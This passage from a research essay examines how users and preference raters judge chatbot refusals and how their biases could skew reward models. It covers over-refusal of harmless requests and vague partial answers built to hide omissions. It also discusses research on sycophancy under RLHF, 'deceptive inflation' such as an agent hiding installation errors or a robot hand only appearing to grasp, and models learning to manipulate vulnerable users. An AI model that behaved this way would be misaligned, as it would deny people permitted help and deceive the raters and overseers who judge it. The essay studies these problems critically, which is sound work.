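A general bad impression of the refusal probably explains part of the effect. The question about appropriateness mentions helpfulness, and the paper lists it directly after a question about how helpful the reply was. If participants saw the questions in that order, those who had just rated a refusal as unhelpful may have carried that low rating over to appropriateness, a form of anchoring.

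Role-playing adds uncertainty because the researchers couldn't confirm that participants kept to their assigned motives. One participant playing an arsonist might have stayed in the role and rated a refusal poorly because an arsonist would, while another might have forgotten the role and judged the question on its own.

The order of the replies matters less. Each kind of refusal appeared equally often in each position, so tiredness can't explain the differences between them. But the refusals always followed the same cycle. In three of the four sequences, the last refusal before the direct one was a vague partial answer, which may have made the direct refusal seem ruder. This could have widened the gap between the two, but it probably didn't cause it.

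One result shows how a wrong refusal could gain approval. When the motive was harmless, adding an explanation raised the refusal's appropriateness rating from 3.1 to 4.2, even though the question gave the chatbot no good reason to refuse. The chatbot supplied that explanation, and the study doesn't test whether a reason users think of themselves would have a similar effect.

### Refusals that users may not notice

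Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as the best way to refuse because it provoked less than half as much dissatisfaction as a direct refusal. But they designed it to create an "illusion of compliance". For example, a user who asks for experiments with household chemicals might learn that the results depend on temperature and other conditions, but not be given any experiments. Users can rate such a reply highly without having consented to the omission, as with the imagined reply that left out how ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets interact.

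Two results suggest that many participants didn't fully realize that the chatbot was holding something back. First, when they rated how far it had complied with the request on a seven-point scale, partial compliance scored only 1.3 points below full compliance, while open refusals scored 3.1 to 4.2 points below it. Second, a malicious motive made every kind of open refusal seem more appropriate and full answers slightly less so. Ratings of vague answers moved in the same direction as those of full answers, which makes sense if people took them for answers. The second result is only a hint, because the shifts were 0.2 to 0.3 points and the paper gives no margin of error for them.

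This style of reply and redirection both give general information in place of what the person asked for, but the chatbot acknowledges this only when it redirects. Satisfaction with redirections was 1.3 points lower. The acknowledgment seems to reduce satisfaction substantially, though it may not account for the whole gap because the two kinds of reply also differed in content.

Some participants may have noticed the evasion and appreciated the tact. Researchers could separate them from those who missed it by asking, after the ratings, whether the chatbot had answered in full or left something out. They could also add a sixth style, a partial answer in which the chatbot states plainly what it is leaving out.

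Until someone does this, developers should be careful about treating high ratings for vague answers as good news. A company that replaced its open refusals with vague answers would probably see its ratings rise, even if it refused as many harmless questions as before. Users who might have complained about a wrong refusal would instead think the chatbot didn't know much.

Current models sometimes refuse without making it obvious. In tests by Li and colleagues, about 10% of refusals were implicit, meaning the model never directly said it wouldn't do what the user asked. They also note that a model can silently reinterpret a request as a harmless one and respond to that. All of their prompts were harmful, so the figure doesn't show how often this happens to people with ordinary questions.

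### Where reward models and users disagree

Zheng and colleagues also used five reward models and GPT-4o to score the five styles. For the neutral questions, most of these models gave higher scores to full or partial compliance when the prompt included a harmless motive, but to direct and explained refusals when it included a malicious one. Human participants preferred full answers, followed by vague ones, in both cases.

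Part of this disagreement comes from the set-up. The automated judges read the malicious motive as part of the prompt, so a reply that ignored it looked reckless. The participants also knew the motive, but the chatbot they were rating had apparently not been given it.

The reward models also disagreed with one another. On 440 requests that looked openly harmful, two ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while the others ranked it lower. A style of refusal that users hate may therefore score well with one reward model and badly with another, so a developer can't assume that user ratings and reward model scores are interchangeable.

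### Votes on real requests

Participants in both experiments rated replies to questions that the researchers had chosen. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter their own prompts, see responses from two models, and vote for one or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand, trained a classifier on them, and used it to sort the responses in 49,938 comparisons. "Technical" refusals cited the model's limitations, such as having no access to current prices, and "ethical" refusals cited safety, legality or propriety.

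| Response | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 39% | 46% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 41% | 51% |

When the other model gave an ordinary answer, technical refusals won 13% of the time and ethical refusals 4%. After Pasch adjusted for which models were competing and for features such as response length, ethical refusals still reduced the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and technical ones by 21.

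People may dislike ethical refusals more than technical ones because they feel accused. Pasch suggests that users can take an ethical refusal as a judgment of their intentions, but a technical one as only an admission of a limitation. This fits the idea that people find fault with a decision that reflects badly on them. The difference may also arise because the two kinds of refusal respond to different requests. A user loses little when a model can't look up today's gold price, since the competing model may not be able to either, but when a model refuses on ethical grounds to tell a joke, the user can see the joke in the competitor's answer alongside.

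Many of the ethical refusals may also have been wrong. OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects content such as hate speech and instructions for crimes, flagged only 30% of the prompts that led to these refusals. The others included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Voters may have been right to vote against those refusals.

Users favored ethical refusals only slightly more often when the tool had flagged the prompt. Refusals won 11% of those comparisons, against 7% for unflagged prompts. For prompts flagged as illicit, refusals won 15% of comparisons and lost 34%. The win rate for hate speech was 17%, but that is only about seven wins in 41 cases. So even where a refusal was probably correct, it lost far more often than it won. This is the opposite distortion again, and it isn't surprising, since the voter had wanted the illicit answer.

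Longer ethical refusals did better, gaining about 9 percentage points for each standard deviation of length, and so did refusals that stayed closer to the subject of the prompt (1.6 points). A longer refusal has room for a reason or an alternative, but Pasch measured only length, so it isn't clear what people liked about the longer refusals.

### Newer refusals sound different

The wording of refusals has since changed a good deal. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026, the figure was between 0% and 4%. Across all 16 models they tested, 55% of refusals offered help with something else, and 39% actually provided an alternative. But the models also frequently described the request as wrong, including in about 40% of refusals concerning suicide and self-harm, where clinical guidance recommends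 a non-judgmental attitude.

These changes could raise or lower ratings. If Wester's participants are a guide, users should welcome the alternatives, but they may resent the moralizing if Pasch is right about why ethical refusals are unpopular. Li and colleagues analysed only the models' responses, not people's reactions to them. The study by Zheng and colleagues is worth repeating with refusals from 2026, because GPT-4o, which wrote the refusals they used, belongs to the older generation.

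### The few who approve

There is good evidence that people, on average, dislike chatbot refusals. This holds whether the refusal is based on ignorance or ethics, whether the question was assigned or the person's own, and whether people rate single replies or choose between two. The ratings show little sign that users generally come to accept refusals, and anyone who thinks they do has to account for that.

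But none of these studies recreated the conditions in which rationalization seems most likely. In the experiments by Laurin and colleagues, people rationalized a restriction when it was final and affected something they cared about. Nahar and colleagues gave people questions they hadn't asked, and Zheng and colleagues gave them motives to imagine. Users of Chatbot Arena had written their own prompts, but whenever only one model refused, the answer they wanted was usually on the same screen, so they had no need to reconcile themselves to going without it. The theory would predict low approval in these circumstances, and these results are weak evidence of how people react when their only source of help refuses.

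The number of people who approve of refusals is also hard to estimate. In the experiment with 18 questions, at most 8% of ratings for unexplained refusals could have been favourable. For rare refusals with a reason, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 30%, and the true share could be much lower. In Chatbot Arena, the 4% win rate of ethical refusals against ordinary answers may reflect almost no approval. Pasch reports that the classifier mislabelled about 12% of responses in a test. It probably made many of those errors by confusing different kinds of refusal and caveat. But if 12% of the supposed ethical refusals were ordinary answers that won at the usual rate of 36%, they alone would have produced a win rate of about 4%. Users may also have chosen some genuine refusals because the other model's answer was bad.

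The studies also don't show why anyone approved of a refusal. A high rating could come from any of the five states of mind described earlier, from real agreement to politeness, and none of the researchers asked people to explain their ratings. Comfort with uncertainty doesn't seem to distinguish the people who approved. In the study by Nahar and colleagues, the gap in satisfaction between answers and refusals was almost identical for people with a high and a low need for closure. Nahar and colleagues also asked the same participants whether it is more ethical for an AI to refuse than to risk giving false information, and the average was 4.12 out of 5. The paper marks this item as "reverse-coded" but doesn't make clear whether 4.12 is the figure before or after the reversal. The average could therefore mean that most people endorse refusals in principle while disliking the ones they get, or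 that most people disagreed that refusing is more ethical.

An average rating also doesn't show which kinds of refusal users approve of. If favourable ratings were spread evenly over all refusals, developers could still find the wrong ones by looking for low ratings. That would be harder if favourable ratings clustered on subjects that users can't judge for themselves, such as how two medicines interact. Wrong refusals on those subjects would then get fewer bad ratings than equally wrong refusals to tell a joke, and the woman's question about ibuprofen would be among the last that developers checked.

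A version of the phone-ban experiment for chatbot refusals could detect rationalization that ratings miss. Researchers would need to use questions that people want answered and ask those people beforehand whether a chatbot should answer each one. They could then see whether people changed their minds after a refusal, even if most were still annoyed enough to rate it poorly.

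## How rationalized judgements would alter preference training

People who compare a chatbot's answers with its refusals mostly prefer the answers, but a few may talk themselves into approving of a refusal. Their effect on training depends on how many there are and whether their errors all favour the same side. Nobody has measured how often raters, the people whose comparisons become preference labels, rationalize refusals. But the formula behind most reward models can be used to calculate the effect of a given amount of rationalization, and psychologists have studied how readily people defend judgements they never made.

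### From votes to rewards

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links people's choices to the values of the things they choose between. For a rater who compares an answer with a refusal, it reads:

chance of preferring the answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d)), where d = value of the answer − value of the refusal

This is the logistic function of the difference in value, d. If the two are equally good, d is 0 and the chance is 50%. If d is 1.39, the chance is 80%. Training a reward model applies the formula in reverse. When 80% of labels favour the answer, the model learns scores that differ by about 1.39, the natural logarithm of 80 ÷ 20.

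The chatbot's own training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then makes high-scoring responses more likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealized version in which training multiplies the odds of answering by e^(βd), where β measures how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to answer or refuse a question before this training. If β is 2 and d is 1.39, it will answer 94% of the time afterwards.

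### One-sided and random errors

Suppose that 80% of raters would prefer the answer on its merits, but a share r of all raters side with the refusal regardless. The rest judge on the merits, so the recorded share preferring the answer is 0.8(1 − r). That share is 60% at r = 0.25 and 50% at r = 0.375. At higher values of r, most labels favor the refusal.

Random errors have a different effect because they go in both directions. If tired raters press the wrong button on 40% of comparisons, the answer loses votes but regains some from raters who prefer the refusal and vote for the answer by accident. The answer's recorded share is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56%. The table compares these cases, again with a chatbot that starts at 50% and a β of 2. All the numbers are illustrative.

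| Errors in the labels | Recorded preference for the answer | Learned difference (d) | How often the trained chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 | 94% |
| 25% of raters always side with the refusal | 60% | 0.41 | 69% |
| 40% of labels flip at random | 56% | 0.24 | 62% |
| 40% of raters always side with the refusal | 48% | −0.08 | 46% |

Random errors do more damage here than a one-sided error of 25%. But they don't change which response ranks higher unless they affect half of the labels, so a developer can make up for them by collecting more labels or training harder. If β rises from 2 to 10, the chatbot with 40% random errors answers 92% of the time, while the one whose raters side with the refusal 40% of the time answers only 31%.

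More labels also make a reversed preference look more certain. Suppose 80% of raters would normally prefer the answer to the refusal, and a developer asks 101 raters about each pair and keeps the majority verdict. If 40% of the labels are flipped at random, the answer wins 89% of the time. If 40% of raters instead side with the refusal regardless of what they would normally prefer, the answer wins 34% of the time, and only 10% of the time with 1,001 raters.

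*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies similar arithmetic to raters under prolonged stress. If a fifth of labels come from strained raters, and strain shifts their preferences by 15 percentage points, the overall preference moves by 3 points, however many labels there are. Raters who share an employer and a workload may also make the same errors. With a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200, 1,000 raters provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. This correlation makes a bias harder to measure but does not make it larger. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a way to test it, and its figures are also illustrative. It predicts that strained raters would favour emotional support over formulaic refusals, so this bias might lower the ratings refusals receive.

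Errors are unlikely to be large enough to reverse raters' general preference for answers. In Chatbot Arena, ethical refusals won only 4% of comparisons with ordinary answers. A rater who can see the answer also has little need to rationalize a refusal, but she might still defer to it. If she doesn't know whether ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets, she may assume that the refusal was the more careful response. On subjects like this, r could be high even if it is close to zero overall. It can also do harm below 0.375. In the table, an r of 0.25 raises the chatbot's refusals from 6% to 31%.

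A few obviously silly refusals might offset a mild bias towards refusing. Shapira and colleagues show that when the formula fits raters' preferences, the average difference in reward depends on the average of the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of votes for one response to votes for the other). Suppose 60% of raters favour the refusal in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth the refusal is so silly that 98% favour the answer. The average slightly favours answering, because near-unanimous votes produce large log-odds. But the reward model can learn to tell the ten cases apart, and it would then still reward refusing in the nine.

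Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the responses that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. They then had a model generate several responses and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of responses, agreement with the user's mistake rose on the prompts where endorsing it had scored higher and fell on the others.

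The experiment did not involve refusals, and the skewed scores were not traced to particular raters. But the mathematics holds for any trait that a response either has or lacks. It also implies that the effect is small where a model almost always answers, because training then has few refusals to reinforce. A bias towards refusals should therefore matter most for questions that a model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses.

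### When annoyance has the same effect

The same arithmetic applies to reactance. Suppose someone asks for help with a crime, the model correctly refuses, and 80% of raters would prefer the refusal on its merits. If 40% of all raters are so irritated by refusals that they vote for the other response, the refusal gets only 48% of the votes, and training pushes the model towards helping. This error is better supported by evidence than rationalization is, since even refusals of illicit requests lost more than twice as often as they won in Chatbot Arena.

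To include both errors, let p be the share of raters who would prefer the answer on its merits, r the share who always side with the refusal, and a the share who always side with the answer. Then:

recorded share for the answer = p(1 − r − a) + a

The developer sees only the result, which very different situations can produce.

| Would prefer the answer on its merits (p) | Always side with the refusal (r) | Always side with the answer (a) | Recorded share for the answer |
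|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 0% | 60% |
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 20% | 0% | 50% | 60% |

The labels make the refusal in the top row seem less bad than it is, and they don't show that the refusal in the bottom row was right. A single label is even less informative, because a vote for the refusal could come from correct judgement or rationalization, and a vote for the answer could come from good judgement or annoyance.

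If the two biases are equally strong on the same pair, they have the same effect as random errors. But they may affect different pairs. Raters might defer to refusals on medicines and resent refusals to tell jokes, and a developer who looked only at the overall average would see neither problem.

Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour have met this difficulty before. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) warns that when someone repeatedly fails to choose what she prefers, an algorithm that treats this systematic bias as random error may infer that she doesn't want it. The paper's method estimates preferences, false beliefs and biases together, but several combinations often fit the same few choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that favouring the simplest combination doesn't resolve this ambiguity.

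### Reasons for choices people never made

Asking raters to explain their choices may not reliably separate good judgement from rationalization, because people often confabulate, which means they sincerely give reasons that did not in fact move them. In a 1977 study by Nisbett and Wilson, 52 passers-by in a shop judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

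In another of their experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and acted either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, while most who saw the warm version found them attractive. The students denied that their liking for the teacher had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version believed instead that his accent and manner had made them like him less. Similarly, a rater who resents a refusal could find fault with its tone and believe that the tone caused her resentment.

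Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about themselves. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that the stocking study does not show that introspection is untrustworthy, because that conclusion mistakes what introspection is supposed to report on. A shopper, for example, may have correctly reported that a pair felt softer without knowing why it did. This defence doesn't help a developer much, because the shopper's choice still depended on where the stockings lay.

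Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found that people will even explain choices they didn't make. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% by any measure. They defended the swapped faces as confidently, and in as much detail, as the faces they had chosen, and some named features that only the rejected face had.

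Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. People noticed swaps between similar faces about as often as swaps between dissimilar ones, so the effect doesn't depend on the options being alike. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports the same effect with jam and tea. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps.

Choice blindness shows that developers can learn little from a fluent explanation about what produced the label. It isn't evidence that people rationalize refusals, because the participants thought they were explaining their own choices, whereas the woman with the headache is explaining a chatbot's decision.

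### Swapped choices and corrupted labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on people doing raters' work. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. The workers did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none.

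Their explanations suggest fewer workers changed their minds than the 91% implies. In 21% of cases the explanation described the swapped-in response, so the worker seems to have adopted a choice she never made. In 34.5% it fitted the response she had originally picked, even though she didn't object to the swap. In another 35.5% it was too vague to match to either. Workers also saw only one response while writing their explanations, whereas many professional labelling tools show both. The swap came after the worker had chosen, so it could not have changed the label.

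In a separate experiment, Wu tested how much bad labels harm a reward model by training on 160,800 comparisons released by Anthropic, with the labels on up to half of them swapped at random. Wu measured the strength of the reward signal as the average gap in score between preferred and rejected responses. This gap halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for a small model and 32.6% for a larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model scored the preferred response higher, changed little. For the small model, it fell by 2.5 percentage points with 20% of labels wrong and by 4.5 points with 30% wrong.

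The Bradley-Terry formula predicts much of this. In the worked example, random errors in about 22% of labels, a rate between Wu's two figures, would halve the learned difference, but the answer would still score higher than the refusal. So a reward model can lose much of its signal and still usually rank responses correctly. But when Wu used the small reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses, their picks got worse as the errors increased. With half of the labels wrong, the picks were no better than random, although the scores the reward model gave them kept rising as it had more responses to choose from.

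Label errors did more harm when the two responses had similar scores. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in score, the small model reversed its preference on 40% of test pairs. Swapping the same number of labels reversed about 20% when the pairs were chosen at random, and 23% when they were the clearest pairs. This is worrying if raters defer mainly when they can't tell which response is better. But Wu did not test whether people are more likely to rationalize on pairs with close scores.

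Neither experiment examined refusals separately, and both simulated the corruption. The errors were random or concentrated on easy or hard pairs, and never consistently favoured one kind of response. A consistent bias could be even harder to detect. Wu left the test labels uncorrupted, so the damage could show up as lower accuracy. If a developer draws training and test labels from the same raters, a reward model that learns their bias will match their test labels, so its accuracy won't reveal the bias.

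### Raters who can't see why the model refused

Raters can also be wrong without being irrational. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when a model has more information than the people judging it. In one example, an AI agent installs software and a rater reads only the log. The agent can run the installation in a way that hides error messages. If the rater takes a clean log as a good sign, training rewards the agent for hiding its failures.

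Lang and colleagues assume that a rater forms a belief about what happened and judges the expected value given that belief. Training then favours whatever looks best to raters. They prove that if this differs from what is really best, and the same events always look the same to raters, the trained model must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. In deceptive inflation, the model scores better by making raters overestimate it more. In overjustification, it does the job less well in order to correct raters' underestimates.

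A refusal without a reason creates this problem because the rater can't tell whether the question was dangerous or a filter misfired. Suppose an answer is worth 0 to her, refusing a dangerous question is worth 2, and refusing a harmless one is worth −2. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that the question was dangerous, the refusal is worth 0.8 to her on average, and the formula gives a 31% chance that she prefers the answer. If only 20% of such questions are dangerous, a rater who knew this would value the refusal at −1.2 and prefer the answer 77% of the time. The uninformed rater's guess is reasonable given how little she knows, but if most raters guess the same way, their errors all favour refusing.

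A model could show deceptive inflation by giving a vague answer that hides what it leaves out, like those in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. It could show overjustification by defending a refusal at length when a short refusal would have been better. Pasch found that longer ethical refusals won more votes, so training on such votes would somewhat favour these long defences.

Knowing what raters believe would help, but Lang and colleagues prove that some ambiguity can remain even with unlimited labels and perfect knowledge of those beliefs. If a wrong refusal and a correct one read exactly the same, the labels show only how raters value the mixture they imagine, not how much worse they would consider the wrong one if they could tell the two apart. In four small simulations, taking raters' beliefs into account produced the best behaviour in three cases where ordinary training failed.

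Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop the idea of treating feedback as a judgement of what the rater thought she saw. They cite a simulated robot hand that earned approval by hovering in front of a ball, because on video it seemed to be grasping the ball. If developers know what the raters believed, they can treat the approval as support for grasping. Similarly, they could treat approval of the ibuprofen refusal as support for refusing dangerous questions, but not for refusing the ibuprofen question. The work is theoretical, and developers would first have to find out what raters believe, which Lang and Forré suggest estimating with AI models.

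### Judgements that the refusal itself changes

Rationalization can also change what the rater wants, whereas in the cases so far only her judgement or information was at fault. The woman with the headache thought a chatbot should answer questions like hers until one refused, and now she thinks it shouldn't. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whose preferences an AI system should satisfy when it can change them.

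In their main example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this beforehand but would be glad about it afterwards. If the system aims to satisfy the preferences he ends up with, it should convert him. The researchers think standard RLHF resembles this approach, because raters judge a response after reading it. If so, a model that refuses a request would get credit for persuading the user that they shouldn't have asked.

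Using only people's initial preferences has the opposite drawback, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him believing in them. And if the woman's tablets really do make ibuprofen risky and the refusal leads her to discover this, her later opinion is better than her earlier one. The researchers compared eight ways of choosing whose preferences count, and found that each either risks encouraging unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system may do nothing.

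*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. A model trained on real users' thumbs-up ratings might similarly learn which users will accept a refusal if it comes with a soothing explanation. But this is less likely, since refusals are rated so poorly that the model would usually get higher ratings by answering.

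### Possible remedies

The most direct way to detect rationalization is to record a judgement before the refusal can influence it. A developer could ask one group of raters whether a chatbot should answer a certain question, and ask a second group the same thing after showing them a chatbot's refusal. Using separate groups keeps people from sticking to their first opinion to seem consistent. About 80 raters per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support for answering from 80% to 60%. Detecting a fall to 76% would take about 1,700 per group for the same chance.

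A fall from the earlier judgement to the later one would not prove rationalization, because raters might have taken the refusal as a sign of danger. The earlier judgement also should not automatically replace the later one, because of lock-in. The developer could use the comparison to identify which questions need an expert, such as a pharmacist who knows whether the refusal was right.

Collecting labels for the same pair from several people reduces random error but not a bias they share. It helps more if the developer keeps every label. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets labelled this way and found conflicting preferences in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. Refusals caused some of these conflicts, such as one over whether a chatbot should help design a video game about overthrowing the US government. Reward models trained in the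 usual way favoured one response about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Training on every label and having the model predict a range of rewards made it better at recognizing pairs on which people disagreed.

A developer who keeps only the majority verdict makes a 52% vote for a refusal look like agreement. Some developers drop disputed pairs altogether, as the original release of one of these datasets did, and so lose the cases in which a wrong refusal divided raters. Disagreement is useful only as a warning that a refusal may be wrong, and there will be little disagreement if nearly all raters defer to the refusal.

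Who rates the responses also matters. Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the responses, because she may share the mistake in it. An independent rater loses nothing when the model refuses, so she should be less inclined to rationalize the refusal or take offence at it. She can still defer to the model on subjects she doesn't know, and nobody has yet tested whether independent ratings of refusals are more accurate.

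Wu recommends making raters state their criteria before they choose. For refusals, the developer could give raters the relevant rules and have them decide what the rules require before they see either response. Raters would then have less room to fit reasons to a refusal afterwards. But they can't learn from the rules whether two medicines interact. Their labels would also record whether a response follows the rules, even if users would find those rules too strict.

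Replacing human raters with AI models would avoid human rationalization but could introduce other errors. Wu asked 15 language models, all now superseded, to choose between two responses, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always objected. But when Wu correctly named a model's choice and urged it to reconsider, a typical model changed its choice about 91% of the time.

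Developers could also correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic, and developers could use the same approach to penalize refusals of harmless questions. This would prevent training from adding to these refusals, but it wouldn't remove those the model already makes. It also requires a reliable detector of harmless questions, and the model may learn to exploit any mistakes the detector makes.

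Finally, developers could mix comparisons whose right answer they already know into the ordinary ones. The share of raters who choose a refusal known to be wrong would indicate how many favor refusals too readily, and the share who reject a refusal known to be right would indicate how many are too hostile to them. Honest mistakes would inflate both figures, but the two figures together could separate biases that are mixed up in ordinary labels. Good test cases would be hard to choose, because developers are most certain about clear-cut refusals, while Wu's results suggest that errors do the most damage on close calls.

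## What satisfaction scores, complaints and appeals fail to record

Unlike paid raters, users don't have to give feedback on a refusal. Complaints, appeals and thumbs-down ratings can fall just because refusals are worded more soothingly, and a company may mistake this for a drop in errors. In one field experiment, adding a sentence to a rejection message reduced contacts with customer support, although the rule behind the rejections stayed the same.

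### A sentence added to declined payments

Tomaino, Abdulhalim and colleagues (2022), in *Denied by an (unexplainable) algorithm*, worked with an e-commerce platform whose algorithm declined purchases when it estimated that buyers didn't have enough money in their accounts. Buyers normally read that the company had blocked the purchase "due to customer-related issues". The study covered 16,399 declined purchases, which averaged about $164. For every seventh one, the researchers added an explanation of the block's purpose: "Company blocks such purchases to ensure the financial well-being of our customers."

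Customers who read the extra sentence were 7.4% less likely to contact customer support, according to *How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by members of the research team. Staff also resolved their inquiries nearly two hours sooner on average. The article adds that every customer who got the standard message contacted support. That is hard to believe of some 14,000 declined purchases, and it may reflect how the researchers selected cases or counted contacts. If that claim is right, the extra sentence kept about 170 of roughly 2,300 buyers from contacting support.

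The standard message already looked like a reason. MSI's *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm*, a summary of a talk on the research, describes it as "placebic", or empty. The experiment therefore compares a purpose explanation with an empty one, not with no explanation at all.

It is unclear whether the customers who kept quiet lost anything. Those who read the extra sentence were no less likely to complete their purchases, so some may have topped up their accounts and tried again. But the published results don't show how many purchases were declined by mistake.

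In a laboratory experiment, people took a test of visual perception. Afterward, some learned what they had done wrong, some read a general statement of purpose, and some got no explanation. Among people who could retake the test, those who learned what they had done wrong were the most satisfied and more likely to retake it. People who couldn't retake it found the two explanations equally satisfying, and both better than none. People seem to have valued details mainly when they could act on them. A company whose decisions are final may therefore satisfy people just as well with a general statement of purpose as by revealing how it decides, even though outsiders would need those details to find a mistake.

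In another experiment, participants got unexpected extra questions. Some read a neutral reason about the aims of the research, and others read that the researchers had singled them out to get more unpaid work from them. People preferred the neutral reason, but they were more satisfied with the unfair one than with no reason. Satisfaction can evidently rise without anyone thinking the decision was right. Perhaps people disliked not knowing, or appreciated the honesty.

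In the last experiment, everyone learned the purpose of the extra questions. Some also read a plain account of how an algorithm had selected them, and others read that it was a "black-box algorithm" that nobody could explain. People were least satisfied with the black-box message, and they were as satisfied with the purpose alone as with the purpose and a plain account. A company that cares only about satisfaction would do better to state a purpose and not mention that it can't explain the decision.

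### Two systems with the same complaint rate

Suppose a system issues 1,000 refusals, of which 300 are wrong. People contest 20% of the wrong refusals and 5% of the correct ones, which makes 60 + 35 = 95 complaints. The company then adds a soothing sentence to its refusals, which halves complaints about the wrong ones and has no effect on the rest. It now gets 30 + 35 = 65 complaints. Complaints have fallen by about a third, but 300 of the 1,000 refusals are still wrong.

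The table compares this with two other possibilities. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Wrong refusals per 1,000 | Complaints | Share of complaints that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 300 | 95 | 63% |
| Soothing sentence halves complaints about wrong refusals | 300 | 65 | 46% |
| Better system, no soothing sentence | 100 | 65 | 31% |
| Resentful users contest 20% of correct refusals | 300 | 200 | 30% |

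A system that adds a soothing sentence to its refusals can have the same complaint rate as a system that makes a third as many mistakes. The company can't work out the error rate from the share of complaints that are justified either, because that share also falls when users resent correct refusals and contest them. This is the opposite distortion, and it might lead staff to think that most complainers are simply angry. Collecting more complaints doesn't help, because the company can observe only the complaint rate and the share of complaints that are justified, and these two numbers depend on three unknowns: how often the system is wrong, how often people contest wrong refusals, and how often they contest correct ones.

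A soothing sentence doesn't necessarily hide mistakes. If it halved only the complaints about correct refusals, staff would have fewer complaints to read and would still hear about as many wrong refusals as before. Tomaino and colleagues' results don't show whether their sentence prevented complaints about correct refusals or wrong ones.

### Insurance denials that few people contest

US health insurers publish some of the figures missing from the payments study. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organization KFF, covers plans bought through the federal website HealthCare.gov. Insurers denied about 85 million claims for care from providers in their networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or about three per thousand, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered. Only 4% of the upheld denials went to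 an independent reviewer.

Patients probably had little reason to appeal many of the 85 million denials. A quarter of the recorded reasons were administrative, such as duplicate claims or missing information, and only 5% concerned medical necessity.

Denials of prior authorization, the approval some treatments need in advance, are more likely to matter to the patient. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) examines private plans that mainly serve people over 65. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered.

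The 80.7% reversal rate covers only denials that were appealed, so it doesn't show what share of all denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and KFF points out that some of the original requests may have lacked the necessary documents. In those cases the insurer could have followed its rules both when it denied the request and when it later approved it. Insurers reversed 9.3% of all denials on appeal and upheld 2.2%. The other 88.5% were not appealed, so the share that insurers would have reversed if everyone had appealed could be anything from 9.3% to 97.8%.

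The newest figures, for 2025, come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans for people with low incomes, and 43% in HealthCare.gov plans. These figures cover only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, so the drop from earlier Medicare Advantage figures doesn't necessarily mean that anything changed.

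The differences between the three programmes may partly reflect who checks the insurers' work. In Medicare Advantage, a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its denial, and government inspectors have suggested that this makes insurers review appeals more carefully. If so, a higher reversal rate could come from better review rather than worse decisions. KFF also notes that insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals, so a reversal rate of 0% could mean that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed.

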